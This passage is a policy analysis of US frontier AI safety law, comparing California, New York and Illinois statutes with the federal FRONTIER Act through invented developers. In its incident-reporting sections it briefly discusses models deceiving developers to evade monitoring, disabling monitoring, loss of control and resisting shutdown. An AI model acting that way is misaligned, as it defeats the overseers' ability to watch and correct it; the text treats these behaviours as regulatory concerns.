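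Cedar escapes the heavier duties because it sells very little. The revenue test is a sensible way to spare companies that can't afford lawyers and auditors, but Cedar has found $4 billion for research and could afford both. Another $25 million in sales would make it large under the federal bill. Under the state laws, it would need more than $500 million in revenue in a single year, which a research lab may never earn. Likewise, a lab that had spent $12 billion on AI but earned only $4 billion would not be "very large" under the federal bill, so it wouldn't need an independent verification organization.

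Whether Elm is a frontier developer depends on the wording of each definition. All four texts count the original training run and any later fine-tuning towards a model's computing total, so Elm's version is a frontier model. In California and New York, however, a frontier developer is someone who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing to exceed the threshold, and Elm used only about 0.3% of the total. An attorney general could argue that the whole total counts because the definition refers back to it, but a court would probably look at what Elm itself did. The Illinois definition omits those words and covers a person who "trains" a frontier model using computing that meets the specifications. Fine-tuning is a kind of training. The federal definition is similar to the Illinois one.

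If Illinois's law does cover Elm, it is too broad. Elm would become a large frontier developer because of its software sales, and would have to write a plan for catastrophic risk even if it had only taught the model to answer questions about invoices. The federal spending test would avoid that result, since Elm has spent far less than $1 billion. But the narrow reading leaves a gap, because fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards for a small fraction of what the model cost to train. Someone who did that to a downloaded model would probably not be a frontier developer under California's law, and the company that first trained the model may not know about it.

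Hawthorn is the largest business of the four, but none of the rules cover it, because revenue and spending matter only after a developer has crossed the computing line. In California, frontier developers are "encouraged, but not required" to report incidents involving models below the line, but this doesn't apply to Hawthorn either, because it is not a frontier developer.

### A model kept inside the company

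A company can't escape the state laws just by keeping its model to itself. Rowan counts as a frontier developer because it trains the model, and as a large one because of its sales. A developer must publish a report on a new model only when it deploys the model, which means making it available to a third party for use, modification or copying. Rowan never does this, so it doesn't have to publish one. It must still publish a framework that includes how it manages the risks of internal use, and send summaries of its assessments of those risks to the state, by default every three months.

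The state must keep those summaries confidential. An analysis by a California State Assembly committee lists this among the concessions in SB 53, because an amendment removed the assessments of internal models from public disclosure. Keeping some details secret makes sense, because a full account of how an unreleased model could help with a cyberattack might help attackers. But as a result, outsiders learn least about the models that nobody outside the company can test.

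If Rowan's older products stopped selling, it would soon stop counting as large, and in California and New York it would have almost no duties that the attorney general could enforce with penalties. It wouldn't have to publish a framework, and it wouldn't have to publish a model report unless it released a model. A well-funded lab that planned to sell nothing until it had built something extraordinary would be in this position from the start. New York's law also applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, so it wouldn't cover a lab that developed, deployed and operated its models only in Texas.

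The federal bill partly addresses this problem. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend any frontier developer's internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk, whatever the company's revenue. That power would cover Cedar, and Rowan even if it had no revenue, but not Hawthorn.

Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act, a competing House bill, has a much larger gap. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of an AI system. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill would cover a system only if its training used over $100 million of computing at US cloud prices and its operator had earned at least $500 million from offering it to others in the previous year. Lieu introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face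 breach, which involved an unreleased OpenAI model and began during an internal test. The bill also excludes incidents that occur in structured testing, so it might well not have covered the breach that prompted it.

### How a fixed line ages

Developers keep finding ways to train models more efficiently, but the threshold stays at 10^26 operations. Suppose, for illustration, that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability halves every year. A model that takes 4 × 10^26 operations to train in 2026 would take 2 × 10^26 in 2027 and 10^26 in 2028. Because the threshold requires "greater than" 10^26, a company building an equally capable model in 2028 would not be covered by any of the four texts. Its model would be just as good at helping someone make a weapon as the 2026 model.

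The 2026 model might be less dangerous in 2028, because defenders also improve. By then, software companies may have used better models to fix the flaws it could exploit. This kind of defense works fairly well for software, which engineers can repair in days, but much less well for biology, where a new vaccine can take months to develop and longer to distribute.

Cheaper chips create the opposite problem. They put 10^26 operations within reach of companies far behind the leaders, so over time a fixed computing threshold covers more firms that legislators hoped to spare. A cost test instead loosens as computing gets cheaper, unless someone updates it. For example, a chip that performs a quadrillion operations a second at full speed would need about 28 million hours to do 10^26 operations. At a hypothetical rent of $3.60 an hour, that would cost $100 million, so Lieu's cost test and the computing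 test would set the same threshold. If the rent dropped to $1.80, a developer could do twice as much training before reaching $100 million.

Distillation can take a model below the threshold more quickly. A developer trains a smaller model to imitate the outputs of a larger one, whose training took a great deal of computing. None of the four texts explicitly counts the larger model's training towards the smaller one's total. They count the original training run and any modification of "a preceding foundation model", but a distilled model is usually a new model with its own, much smaller training run. New York's 2025 text covered some models distilled from frontier models, but legislators dropped that clause when they adopted California's definition.

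The biggest companies also benefit from this, because a developer's framework has to apply only to its frontier models. A distilled model below 10^26 operations isn't one, even when a large frontier developer makes it. A careful company would test its small models anyway. The laws also don't count the computing a model uses after training, although a model given longer to work on a problem can often solve harder ones.

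California's legislators expected at least part of this, finding in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions. It must consider whether companies can tell in advance that the law applies to them and whether outsiders can check this, but it must aim to keep the law focused on models "at the frontier". As the best models get bigger, that aim suggests raising the threshold, which would exempt more models that were once at the frontier.

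The FRONTIER Act has a better aim but doesn't give the regulator enough power to achieve it. The Under Secretary for AI Security, a Commerce Department official, would review the thresholds at least every two years. The official would have to choose the levels that best identify the models and developers presenting catastrophic risk, taking account of "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency", but could only raise the thresholds. If better training methods made models trained with 5 × 10^25 operations dangerous, and the official found that the threshold should be lower, Congress would still need to pass another law to lower it.

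### How narrow coverage should be

There is a good case for starting with few companies. Scott Franklin, a Republican sponsor of the federal bill, says it focuses on only "the handful of companies" building the most advanced models (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). McDonald Hopkins expects the Illinois law to affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, among others (*Big tech, meet big oversight*). Companies of that size can afford an audit, and dangerous abilities have usually appeared first in their models. Testing those models can therefore warn everyone else what smaller developers will be able to build a year or two later.

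Limited staff is another reason to cover only a few companies. New York will charge large developers for the whole cost of administering its law, so money need not be the main difficulty there, although the fees in the federal bill would cover only the cost of registering them. Qualified people are harder to find, as Irwin showed for outside auditors, and the government would be recruiting from the same small group. An office that reads ten safety frameworks closely will probably catch more problems than an office that just files two hundred. A broader rule would also make small firms pay for much of the same legal advice as Google, out of far smaller budgets.

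These arguments don't justify every gap. Very few labs spend $1 billion on AI while earning almost nothing, so covering them would take little staff time, and labs with that much money aren't struggling start-ups. The federal bill could drop its $50 million revenue test for large developers and rely on spending alone. The states could treat a developer as large if it met either a revenue or a spending test. These changes might bring a few non-profit research projects under the heavier duties, but a non-profit that spends $1 billion on AI can afford a safety plan.

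Fine-tuning needs more care, because many businesses do it and very few of them create a catastrophic risk. Sending them all a questionnaire about the 10^26 threshold would waste time. Lawmakers could exempt ordinary fine-tuning and cover developers that add a large amount of their own computing or deliberately remove a frontier model's safeguards before passing it on. Developers who remove safeguards would be hard to find, since some would be anonymous individuals, but the law would apply once they were found.

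Hawthorn is the hardest case. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would cover it, but would also cover an unknown number of companies whose models do nothing alarming, and efficient developers would eventually get under the new threshold too. A better option is to let the regulator designate a model when tests show it can do the same dangerous things as models already above the threshold. That gives officials more discretion, and De Mooy's complaints about secret federal reviews show how badly discretion can work without published criteria. The regulator should have to publish its reasons, with sensitive details removed, and a company should be able to challenge them in court.

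The bill lets the regulator raise the threshold but not lower it, for a sensible reason. A start-up below the threshold can raise money and hire people without worrying that an official will suddenly bring it under the law. But the bill already requires 180 days' notice before a higher threshold takes effect, and requiring the same notice for a lower one would protect most of that certainty. Congress could also set a minimum that the regulator could never go below. Without some power to lower the threshold, the bill relies on Congress to notice that training has become more efficient and to act in time, and Congress has gone years without passing a frontier AI law.

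## Turning a company's safety plan into a legal duty: the state laws

California, New York and Illinois each require the large developers they cover to publish their own safety frameworks and follow them. The laws let each developer decide which tests its models must pass and how much risk is too much, but the state's attorney general can sue a developer that breaks its own rules.

*California SB 53* (2025), the enacted law as archived by AGORA, requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. California's legislators accepted that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but found that not all reported consistently or fully enough. For a company that already had a good framework, the biggest change was the duty to comply with it.

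### What SB 53 requires

The framework must describe how the company "approaches" ten topics. Four of them are how it sets and tests thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies when a model crosses one, how it reviews those safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house, and how it uses outside assessors. The other six are the security of unreleased model weights, the response to serious incidents, the risks of internal use, recognised technical standards, internal governance, and updates to the framework. The word "approaches" is loose enough that a company that never uses outside assessors could probably satisfy that part by saying so.

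A transparency report connects this general plan to a particular model. Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about a new or substantially modified model. A large developer must also summarise its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, say how far outside evaluators took part, and describe what else it did to follow its framework. It can redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, but it must generally describe what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

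Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The definition is narrow. Theft of model weights and loss of control over a model count only if they result in death or injury. So if a foreign intelligence service copied a frontier model's weights, the developer wouldn't have to report the theft under SB 53 until someone got hurt. The definition also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage. It covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. New York and Illinois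 use the same definition.

SB 53 bans misleading statements not only about catastrophic risk but also about how a developer manages it and, for large developers, whether they are following their frameworks. A statement is exempt only if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. An executive who sincerely believed that staff had tested a model, but never asked them, might meet the first condition but not the second. The ban also covers statements made outside the framework, so a company that publishes a modest plan risks violating the law if it falsely claims to do more in a blog post.

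Outsiders will often learn of a false statement only if an employee tells them. SB 53 protects employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can go to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger. An employee who sues over retaliation, such as dismissal, must show that her disclosure more likely than not contributed to it. The company then has to prove, by the higher standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have dismissed her anyway. These protections don't extend to disclosures to journalists, and they cover employees, so an outside evaluator working in Anthropic's offices might not qualify.

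SB 53 lets a company follow a federal incident-reporting rule instead of California's if the Office of Emergency Services accepts the federal rule as substantially equivalent or stricter. A company that chooses the federal rule breaks California law if it violates that rule. Federal guidance documents can also qualify, so guidance that isn't binding under federal law could become enforceable in California against a company that chose to follow it. The company would still have to publish and follow its framework, because the substitution covers only incident reporting.

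### What New York and Illinois add

| Duty or power | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to follow a published framework starts | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| What the framework must do | Describe how the company "approaches" ten topics | Describe "in detail" how it "handles" the same topics | Describe how it "approaches" the same topics |
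| Normal deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after a determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours after a reasonable belief |
| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Required every year |
| Whistleblower protection in the act | Yes | No | Yes |
| What federal rules can replace | Incident reporting | Incident reporting, with copies to the state | The whole act, if the federal rules also require equivalent audits |
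| General power to add reporting duties by regulation | No | Yes | No |

Pozza, Scott and White (2026) explain in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that the final version of New York's law is a chapter amendment, a follow-up bill that rewrites a law already passed. It omits the third-party audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts, according to MultiState. It makes up for some of this by giving a new office in the Department of Financial Services power to write regulations (New York State Senate, 2026). The office can consider further reporting and publication requirements, including what a company must disclose after an incident. Such requirements could fill the gap LaRoche found in the state laws.

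Regulations could also define "in detail". The office might decide, for example, that a company hasn't described a threshold in detail unless it names the test used to measure that threshold. That would make vague frameworks harder to defend. But the extra powers concern information, and the office probably couldn't use them to set a maximum level of risk.

The shorter deadline matters most when a company is still working out what happened. Suppose engineers find logs on a Monday that strongly suggest a model disabled its monitoring, and confirm it eleven days later. In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours probably start on that Monday. In California, the company could argue that it discovered the incident only when it confirmed it, which would give it another 15 days to report.

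Illinois became the third state with such a law, and the first to require audits, when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Late amendments clarified the auditors' qualifications and what an audit should include, and moved the effective date from 2027 to 2028, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. Under the enacted text, the framework duty and the audit duty both begin on 1 January 2028, so no audit can cover a full year of compliance with the framework duty until 2029.

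The text from the Illinois General Assembly requires the auditor to judge whether the company "substantially complied" with the act's framework section, describe any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls. The framework section includes the transparency reports and the ban on false statements, but not incident reporting or whistleblower protection. The company must give the auditor unredacted versions of everything it has published under the act, though it can require the auditor to read them on its premises and limit note-taking. Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The company has 30 days to publish the auditor's report with redactions. State officials have an express right only to the redacted version.

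Illinois and California both require large developers to give worried employees an anonymous internal reporting channel, with monthly updates. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) also describes this duty as going beyond California's law, but California's SB 53 already contains it in almost the same words. California's protection is stronger in one respect, because it lets covered employees bring their own retaliation suits and recover legal fees, as Wilson Sonsini notes. The Illinois act creates no such right, although employees there can still use the state's general whistleblower law.

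### California's auditors and verifiers

California still doesn't require any frontier developer to undergo an audit, but on 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills that prepare for audits. In MLex (2026), Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum calls them a first step in building the infrastructure for future audit requirements, and predicts that 2027 will be "the year of the AI audit".

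SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to develop, by 1 January 2028, criteria for recognising independent verification organizations, which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI models, and procedures for withdrawing that recognition. Under the chaptered text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), nobody has to hire one of these organizations, or undergo an audit, to develop or sell AI. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* likewise calls the scheme "voluntary". A company might volunteer because an audit that met the state's standards would be relevant evidence if someone sued it for harm, although the audit wouldn't decide the case. An earlier version, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly, included a state AI safety commission and audits against an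 "advanced safety standard", but the enacted law has neither.

AB 1405 regulates a broader group of auditors. From 1 January 2029, only auditors on a state register may check the controls that an AI company needs to comply with state law. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors can't review their own work or negotiate for a job with the company during the audit. They also can't assign anyone who worked on the same subject at the company in the previous 12 months. In their report, they must state what they couldn't check and, if the audit covers the company's own safety protocols, whether the company followed them. Licensed accountants can meet many of these requirements by following their own professional rules.

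A firm hired for the Illinois audit might also need to register in California, because a large developer needs many of the same controls to comply with SB 53. California's independence rules would then improve the Illinois audits, which have a shorter list of conflicts of interest to avoid.

### One promise, five wordings

How much the duty to comply achieves depends on how a company words its promises. Suppose Alder, the invented developer, is now a large frontier developer. Its framework places a model at Level 3 if the model gives a biology graduate substantial help in making a known pathogen. Alder wants to promise not to deploy such a model without a filter that blocks requests for help with weapons. It could word that promise in several ways.

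| Alder's wording | What the attorney general must prove | Alder's escape |
|---|---|---|
| "We will not deploy a Level 3 model unless our filter blocks 99% of requests in our published weapons test." | The model was at Level 3, the filter scored below 99%, and Alder deployed the model | Never test the model for Level 3 |
| "We will not deploy a model that we have determined to be at Level 3 without the filter." | Alder had made that determination | Delay the determination |
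| "We will not deploy a Level 3 model without appropriate safeguards." | The safeguards were not appropriate | Call its existing safeguards appropriate |
| "We aim not to deploy a Level 3 model without the filter." | Alder did not really have that aim | Say that it tried |
| "We will not deploy a Level 3 model without the filter unless a competitor has released a similar model." | No competitor had released a similar model | Wait for a competitor to go first |

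The wording in the top row creates the clearest duty because it depends on a number and an event. Alder could close the remaining loophole by adding that it will test every new frontier model before deployment, by a named method, and treat any untested model as Level 3. "Appropriate safeguards" is much harder to enforce, but the attorney general could still use the ban on misleading statements if Alder told the public its safeguards were appropriate after its own safety team had written that they were inadequate.

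All five promises may also fail to cover internal use. If Alder uses "deploy" in SB 53's sense, which excludes internal use, it can run a Level 3 model inside the company for months without the filter. Its framework must also cover risks from internal use, but Alder can choose weaker wording for that part.

A company can also change its promise. SB 53 requires a company that makes a material change to its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The state doesn't have to approve the change, and the law sets no standard for the justification. A company could probably justify a change by pointing out that its competitors have released similar models. Even if Anthropic's old pledge to pause development had been part of its framework under SB 53, the company could have dropped it by publishing the change and an explanation.

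Whether Alder can defend itself may depend on whether it lowers its standard before or after deploying the model. Suppose its filter blocks 93% of the test requests. If Alder deploys the model on 1 March and lowers the standard to 90% on 2 March, it has already broken the old promise. If it lowers the standard on 1 March and deploys on 2 March, it will say that it followed the framework in force, and it can argue that it has until 31 March to publish the new one. By then, customers will have been using the model for four weeks.

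The attorney general can reasonably argue that the old framework binds Alder until it publishes the new one, because SB 53 requires a company to comply with the framework it publishes. The statute doesn't settle the point. Alder would also struggle to keep the change quiet, because its transparency report is due no later than deployment and must summarise the steps it took to follow the framework. A report that implied compliance with the 99% standard would be misleading. Legislators could remove most of the doubt by making a weaker framework take effect only 30 days after publication. The same problem arises in all three states because they have the same rule on changes.

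### Can a company just write a weak plan?

Critics point out that a company can write a plan that demands very little and then follow it faithfully. Suppose Birch, Alder's rival, calls a model dangerous only if it can design and release a new pathogen without human help. Birch could then release a model that guides a person through most of the work, with no filter, and still comply with its framework. If Alder left its strict promise in its framework but deployed a model with a filter that scored only 97%, it could face a penalty while Birch faced none.

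The ten required topics limit this a little. The attorney general can penalise a large developer for failing to publish a "compliant document", so a framework with no thresholds or no section on internal use would be unlawful. But the statutes set no minimum for what a framework must contain under each topic. Birch has described how it defines a threshold, even though the threshold is useless. New York's requirement for detail might make that description more precise without improving the threshold.

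Audits do more to check that a company follows its safety plan than to make the plan stricter. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois law as a move from documenting how companies manage risk to demonstrating that their processes are "actually operating as intended". This improves on self-reporting, since an auditor could discover that Alder's filter was switched off on weekends. But the auditor still measures Birch against Birch's own plan, as under the third layer of the White House accord. California's verification organizations, by contrast, will have expertise in assessing the risks themselves, but Birch doesn't have to hire one.

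Publication may put some pressure on Birch, because everyone can read its threshold next to Alder's. The common list of topics also makes the two frameworks easier to compare than the scattered documents Wang and colleagues had to search. A legislator, a prospective employee or a bank choosing between the two companies might ask Birch why its standard is so low. Such pressure works best on companies that care about their reputation for safety, and the chemical industry's experience suggests that it won't do much to the others.

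Complying with a weak plan also doesn't necessarily protect a company from other laws. SB 53 provides that its duties add to existing ones rather than replace them, and the New York and Illinois laws do too. Birch couldn't defeat a negligence claim just by showing that it had followed its framework.

The critics are right that these laws don't make a company's plan safe. But most frontier developers had already made some demanding promises in their frameworks, and a company must now keep those promises or weaken them in public. Birch must also report incidents, tell the truth and not retaliate against whistleblowers, however weak its plan is. Illinois could go further by asking its auditors to say whether a company's thresholds and safeguards are reasonable compared with those of other developers. Auditors might disagree, and few people are qualified to judge, but Birch would at least have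 to publish the opinion.

### The free speech objection

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as restrict it. A company could therefore argue that a state can't force it to publish its views on catastrophic risk. xAI, now called SpaceXAI, has made a similar argument against AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data.

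In March 2026 federal district judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend AB 2013, concluding that it probably didn't violate the First Amendment. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces his reasoning. Because the required summaries help the public choose between companies' models, he treated them as commercial speech, which gets less protection than political speech. He also found nothing in the law's wording to suggest that California was trying to influence the output of xAI's models. The case went to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California.

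The result depends heavily on how closely the court examines the law. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains that the company wants "strict scrutiny", which few disclosure laws would survive. Judge Bernal used an intermediate test, which requires the state to show a valid interest in the disclosure. California prefers "rational basis" review, which is easier still to pass. Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports that the state also told the court the law advances "an important governmental interest", so California presumably thinks the law can pass the intermediate test too. A broad ruling for the company could threaten SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. A ruling based on the company's other claims, that the law is vague or destroys trade secrets, would probably do less damage. SB 53 also lets companies redact trade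 secrets.

The safety laws are harder to defend than AB 2013 in two ways. Judge Bernal's reasoning relies on disclosures that help customers choose, but a bank buying a chatbot may not care whether the same model could help a stranger make a weapon. Deciding which risks are catastrophic also takes more judgement than listing datasets. xAI has already challenged rules of that sort in an April 2026 lawsuit over Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. *xAI Sues To Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date* (Cahill, 2026) reports xAI's claim that the law compels disclosures based on content and viewpoint.

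The safety laws are easier to defend in other ways. Preventing mass deaths is a stronger reason to require disclosure than helping customers compare products. The states also let each company choose its own thresholds and explain them in its own words. That freedom lets Birch write a weak plan, but it also makes it harder to argue that the state is dictating Birch's views. If legislators prescribed the thresholds, they would do better to regulate what Birch does with a dangerous model than to make it publish a statement agreeing that the model is dangerous.

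If a court struck down SB 53's publication requirement, the rest of the act could survive, because its other provisions stay in force where they can work without the one struck down. The duties to write a framework and comply with it regulate conduct more than speech, and incident reports go confidentially to the state, so a court might leave all of these in place. But outsiders could no longer read a company's framework and notice that the company had departed from it.

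## Writing a federal rule and fitting it to the state laws

The state laws let each developer decide how much risk is too much. The FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would give part of that decision to a federal official and to licensed outside assessors. It would also let the Commerce Department stop a dangerous model. But as first written, it would prevent the states from enforcing the central duties in their own frontier AI laws.

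### Duties that grow with the developer

Under the bill as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, every frontier developer would have to publish a report on each new model and tell the Commerce Department about any critical safety incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one had happened. Large developers would have to publish and follow a safety framework, register with the department, and undergo an independent audit of their compliance every year. The largest would also need an independent verification organization.

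Much of this comes from the state laws, with some improvements. Theft of model weights and loss of control over a model would count as incidents even if they hurt nobody. The state laws set no minimum requirements for frameworks, but the Under Secretary for AI Security would have 180 days to issue them. These requirements might address the weak threshold set by Birch, the invented developer whose plan calls a model dangerous only if it can design and release a pathogen without human help. A regulation could require every framework to set a threshold at the point where a model gives a biology graduate substantial help.

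Birch would reply that the official can prescribe only which topics a framework covers. It could quote the Office of Rep. Trahan, one of the sponsors, which describes the rulemaking power as "narrow". Congress could settle the argument by adding that the minimum requirements may include minimum levels of safety.

The bill is weaker than California's law in other respects. Its rules against false statements by developers apply only to particular documents, such as model reports, registration statements and the reports that very large developers file after an assessment. They wouldn't cover a blog post in which Alder, Birch's rival, exaggerated how well its filter worked. The bill also doesn't protect whistleblowers.

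### The licensed assessors

The annual auditor would check whether Alder had followed its plan, while an independent verification organization would also judge whether the plan was good enough. To get a licence, the organization would have to convince the Under Secretary that it was independent of the AI industry and that its methods were adequate. It would then report at least every six months, sending each report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time.

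The bill gives these organizations a cost-benefit test. A developer's safeguards are adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of how likely and how large each is. Suppose a model would bring $60 billion in benefits but carry a 1% chance of a disaster costing $5 trillion. The expected loss is $50 billion, so the model would pass on a simple calculation. The disaster's victims might disagree, particularly if most of the benefits went to the developer and its customers. Assessors would also have very little evidence for the 1% figure. A fixed limit on the chance of catastrophe would at least stop a developer from justifying more danger by promising more benefits, although someone would still have to estimate that chance.

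Alder would choose its own assessor, which gives assessors a reason to be lenient. The bill counters this by requiring the Under Secretary to revoke an assessor's licence if a model it verified turns out to have inadequate safeguards. The assessor can keep its licence if it had identified the problem and recommended a good remedy that the developer failed to carry out. Victims of a catastrophe would have little legal recourse against the assessor, because they could sue only for death or serious injury and would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence.

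The bill is vague about whether a developer must follow its assessor's advice. Suppose Alder has grown into a very large developer, and its assessor recommends a better filter. Alder must reply within 14 days, saying what it has done or intends to do. The assessor then has seven days to say whether that is enough, and the Under Secretary sees the result. But the bill doesn't expressly require Alder to install the filter. The Under Secretary must write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action", and those might require it, though Alder could argue that the phrase refers to an assessor's failings rather than its own.

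The scheme could also start very late. The bill gives very large developers at least a year to hire an assessor after the Under Secretary licenses the first one able to take on a client, but it sets no deadline for that first licence. A shortage of qualified people, or an Under Secretary who disliked the scheme, could delay it for years.

### Stopping a model in an emergency

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". An order could stop all of this activity or only part of it, such as access for certain customers or any use without a particular safeguard.

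The process normally starts with notice to the developer and a chance to fix the problem. The Secretary can skip this if the danger is too urgent, but must explain why in writing. A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination. A final order needs a full written finding, with the facts and reasons behind it. If the Secretary served a provisional order on Alder on 1 March, and both sides used nearly all the time available, the case would go like this:

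| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 March | The provisional order takes effect |
| 11 March | Alder asks for a hearing on the last possible day |
| 10 April | The Secretary reaches the deadline for holding the hearing and deciding |
| 14 April | The Secretary makes the full finding and issues a final order, which Alder can challenge in court |
| 15 April | The provisional order would have lapsed, after 45 days, without a final order |
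| 13 July | The final order lapses after 90 days unless the Secretary renews it on a fresh finding |

The provisional order lapses seven days after the Secretary's decision, so an earlier hearing shortens the timetable. If Alder asked for a hearing and the Secretary hadn't decided by 15 April, the order would lapse and the Secretary couldn't issue another on the same facts. At the hearing, the Secretary must show Alder the information behind the order and prove that adequate evidence supports it. However, the Secretary chooses who conducts the hearing.

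Only the federal district court in Washington, D.C. could review the order. The court could overturn a final order that was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful, but suing wouldn't automatically pause the order. Alder would wait 44 days before a judge considered whether the Secretary had good evidence, though it could bring a constitutional challenge sooner.

Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft from Anthropic under which the Commerce Department could halt a model only by asking a federal judge in Washington to order it. That protects a company from a mistaken or vindictive Secretary, but it could delay the response if a model were already helping someone attack a power grid. Six weeks is a long time to keep a product off the market on a preliminary view, and courts regularly decide urgent requests within days, so Congress could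 let the Secretary act first and give the company a hearing before a judge within a week.

The trigger should also be revised. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, which doesn't require the catastrophe itself to be close. On that reading, a model that might well contribute to an attack in three years presents a risk today, and a Secretary could stop almost any model that worried the assessors. Anthropic's draft refers to a near-term risk, which is closer to what most people mean by an emergency.

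An order would be much less useful against an open-weight model, whose weights the developer has published for anyone to download. The order would apply to modified versions and to later models trained largely on the original's outputs. It would bind Alder, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acted with them. But it would probably not bind a stranger who had already downloaded the weights and ran them independently.

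### Closing the other federal routes

The bill would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials couldn't avoid the time limits and the hearing by using an older law, and a developer could go to court if they tried. The sponsors introduced the bill a month after the export control order that shut down Anthropic's models, so developers had reason to want this clause.

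How much the clause protects developers depends on the reason officials give. An order to keep technology away from foreign nationals might fall outside the clause even if it took the same model offline. The clause covers an action that rests on imminent catastrophic risk "in substantial part", so a developer could try to prove that officials had given a false reason. That would be difficult if officials kept their deliberations secret.

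The clause could also interfere with other safety bills. If Congress passed both the FRONTIER Act and Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act, the Department of Homeland Security couldn't use its new shutdown power against an imminent catastrophic risk unless Lieu's bill expressly mentioned the FRONTIER Act's emergency section. Congress can change this in a later statute, but it would be better to decide now which department is in charge.

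### What the rival proposals would do about a refusal

Suppose Birch refuses to register, publish a framework or admit an assessor. Under the FRONTIER Act, the attorney general could seek daily fines and a court order requiring Birch to comply. The Secretary couldn't issue an emergency order just because Birch had refused, since that power depends on how dangerous the model is.

A Senate bill would have given the government access to models for 45 days before release, but it was blocked in September. A duty to provide access lets the government act early against a company that refuses, because withholding the model is a breach whether or not the model turns out to be dangerous.

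Lieu's bill would require covered companies to be able to shut down their systems and to report certain incidents within 15 days. According to Broadband Breakfast, Homeland Security could then order a slowdown or shutdown, after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials. This would give the government power over a company that refused to stop after something went wrong, but much less over one that refused to test.

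The *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until Congress had set up an agency to protect the public, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Its definition of superintelligence includes abilities such as speeding up AI research and continuing to run when a person tries to switch it off. A company's willingness to cooperate would be almost irrelevant, because a company that wanted to carry on would have to argue that its work fell outside the pause. Amodei still opposes a general pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

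Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer take a position closer to the FRONTIER Act. Their outline for a SAFE AI Act, which is separate from Senator Mark Warner's proposal of the same name, would require safety frameworks and incident reports. A company that refused would face civil penalties, and the government could stop a model that posed a serious and immediate danger (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The sponsors are still drafting the bill.

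Pramila Jayapal's proposal would treat a holdout most severely, because an AI company would need a federal charter to operate at all. But her framework doesn't define an AI company, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) points out, so it is unclear which companies would need one.

### The fight over state laws

Preemption means that federal law overrides state law. Full preemption bars states from regulating a subject, even with rules stricter than the federal one. Floor preemption overrides only state rules weaker than the federal one.

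In 2025 the technology industry came close to a much broader kind of preemption, a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in a budget bill. The Senate removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. In December President Trump tried to block state AI laws without Congress by signing Executive Order 14365, which required the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge them in court. The order also cut off some federal broadband money from states whose AI laws the administration considered "onerous", as Broadband Breakfast reports.

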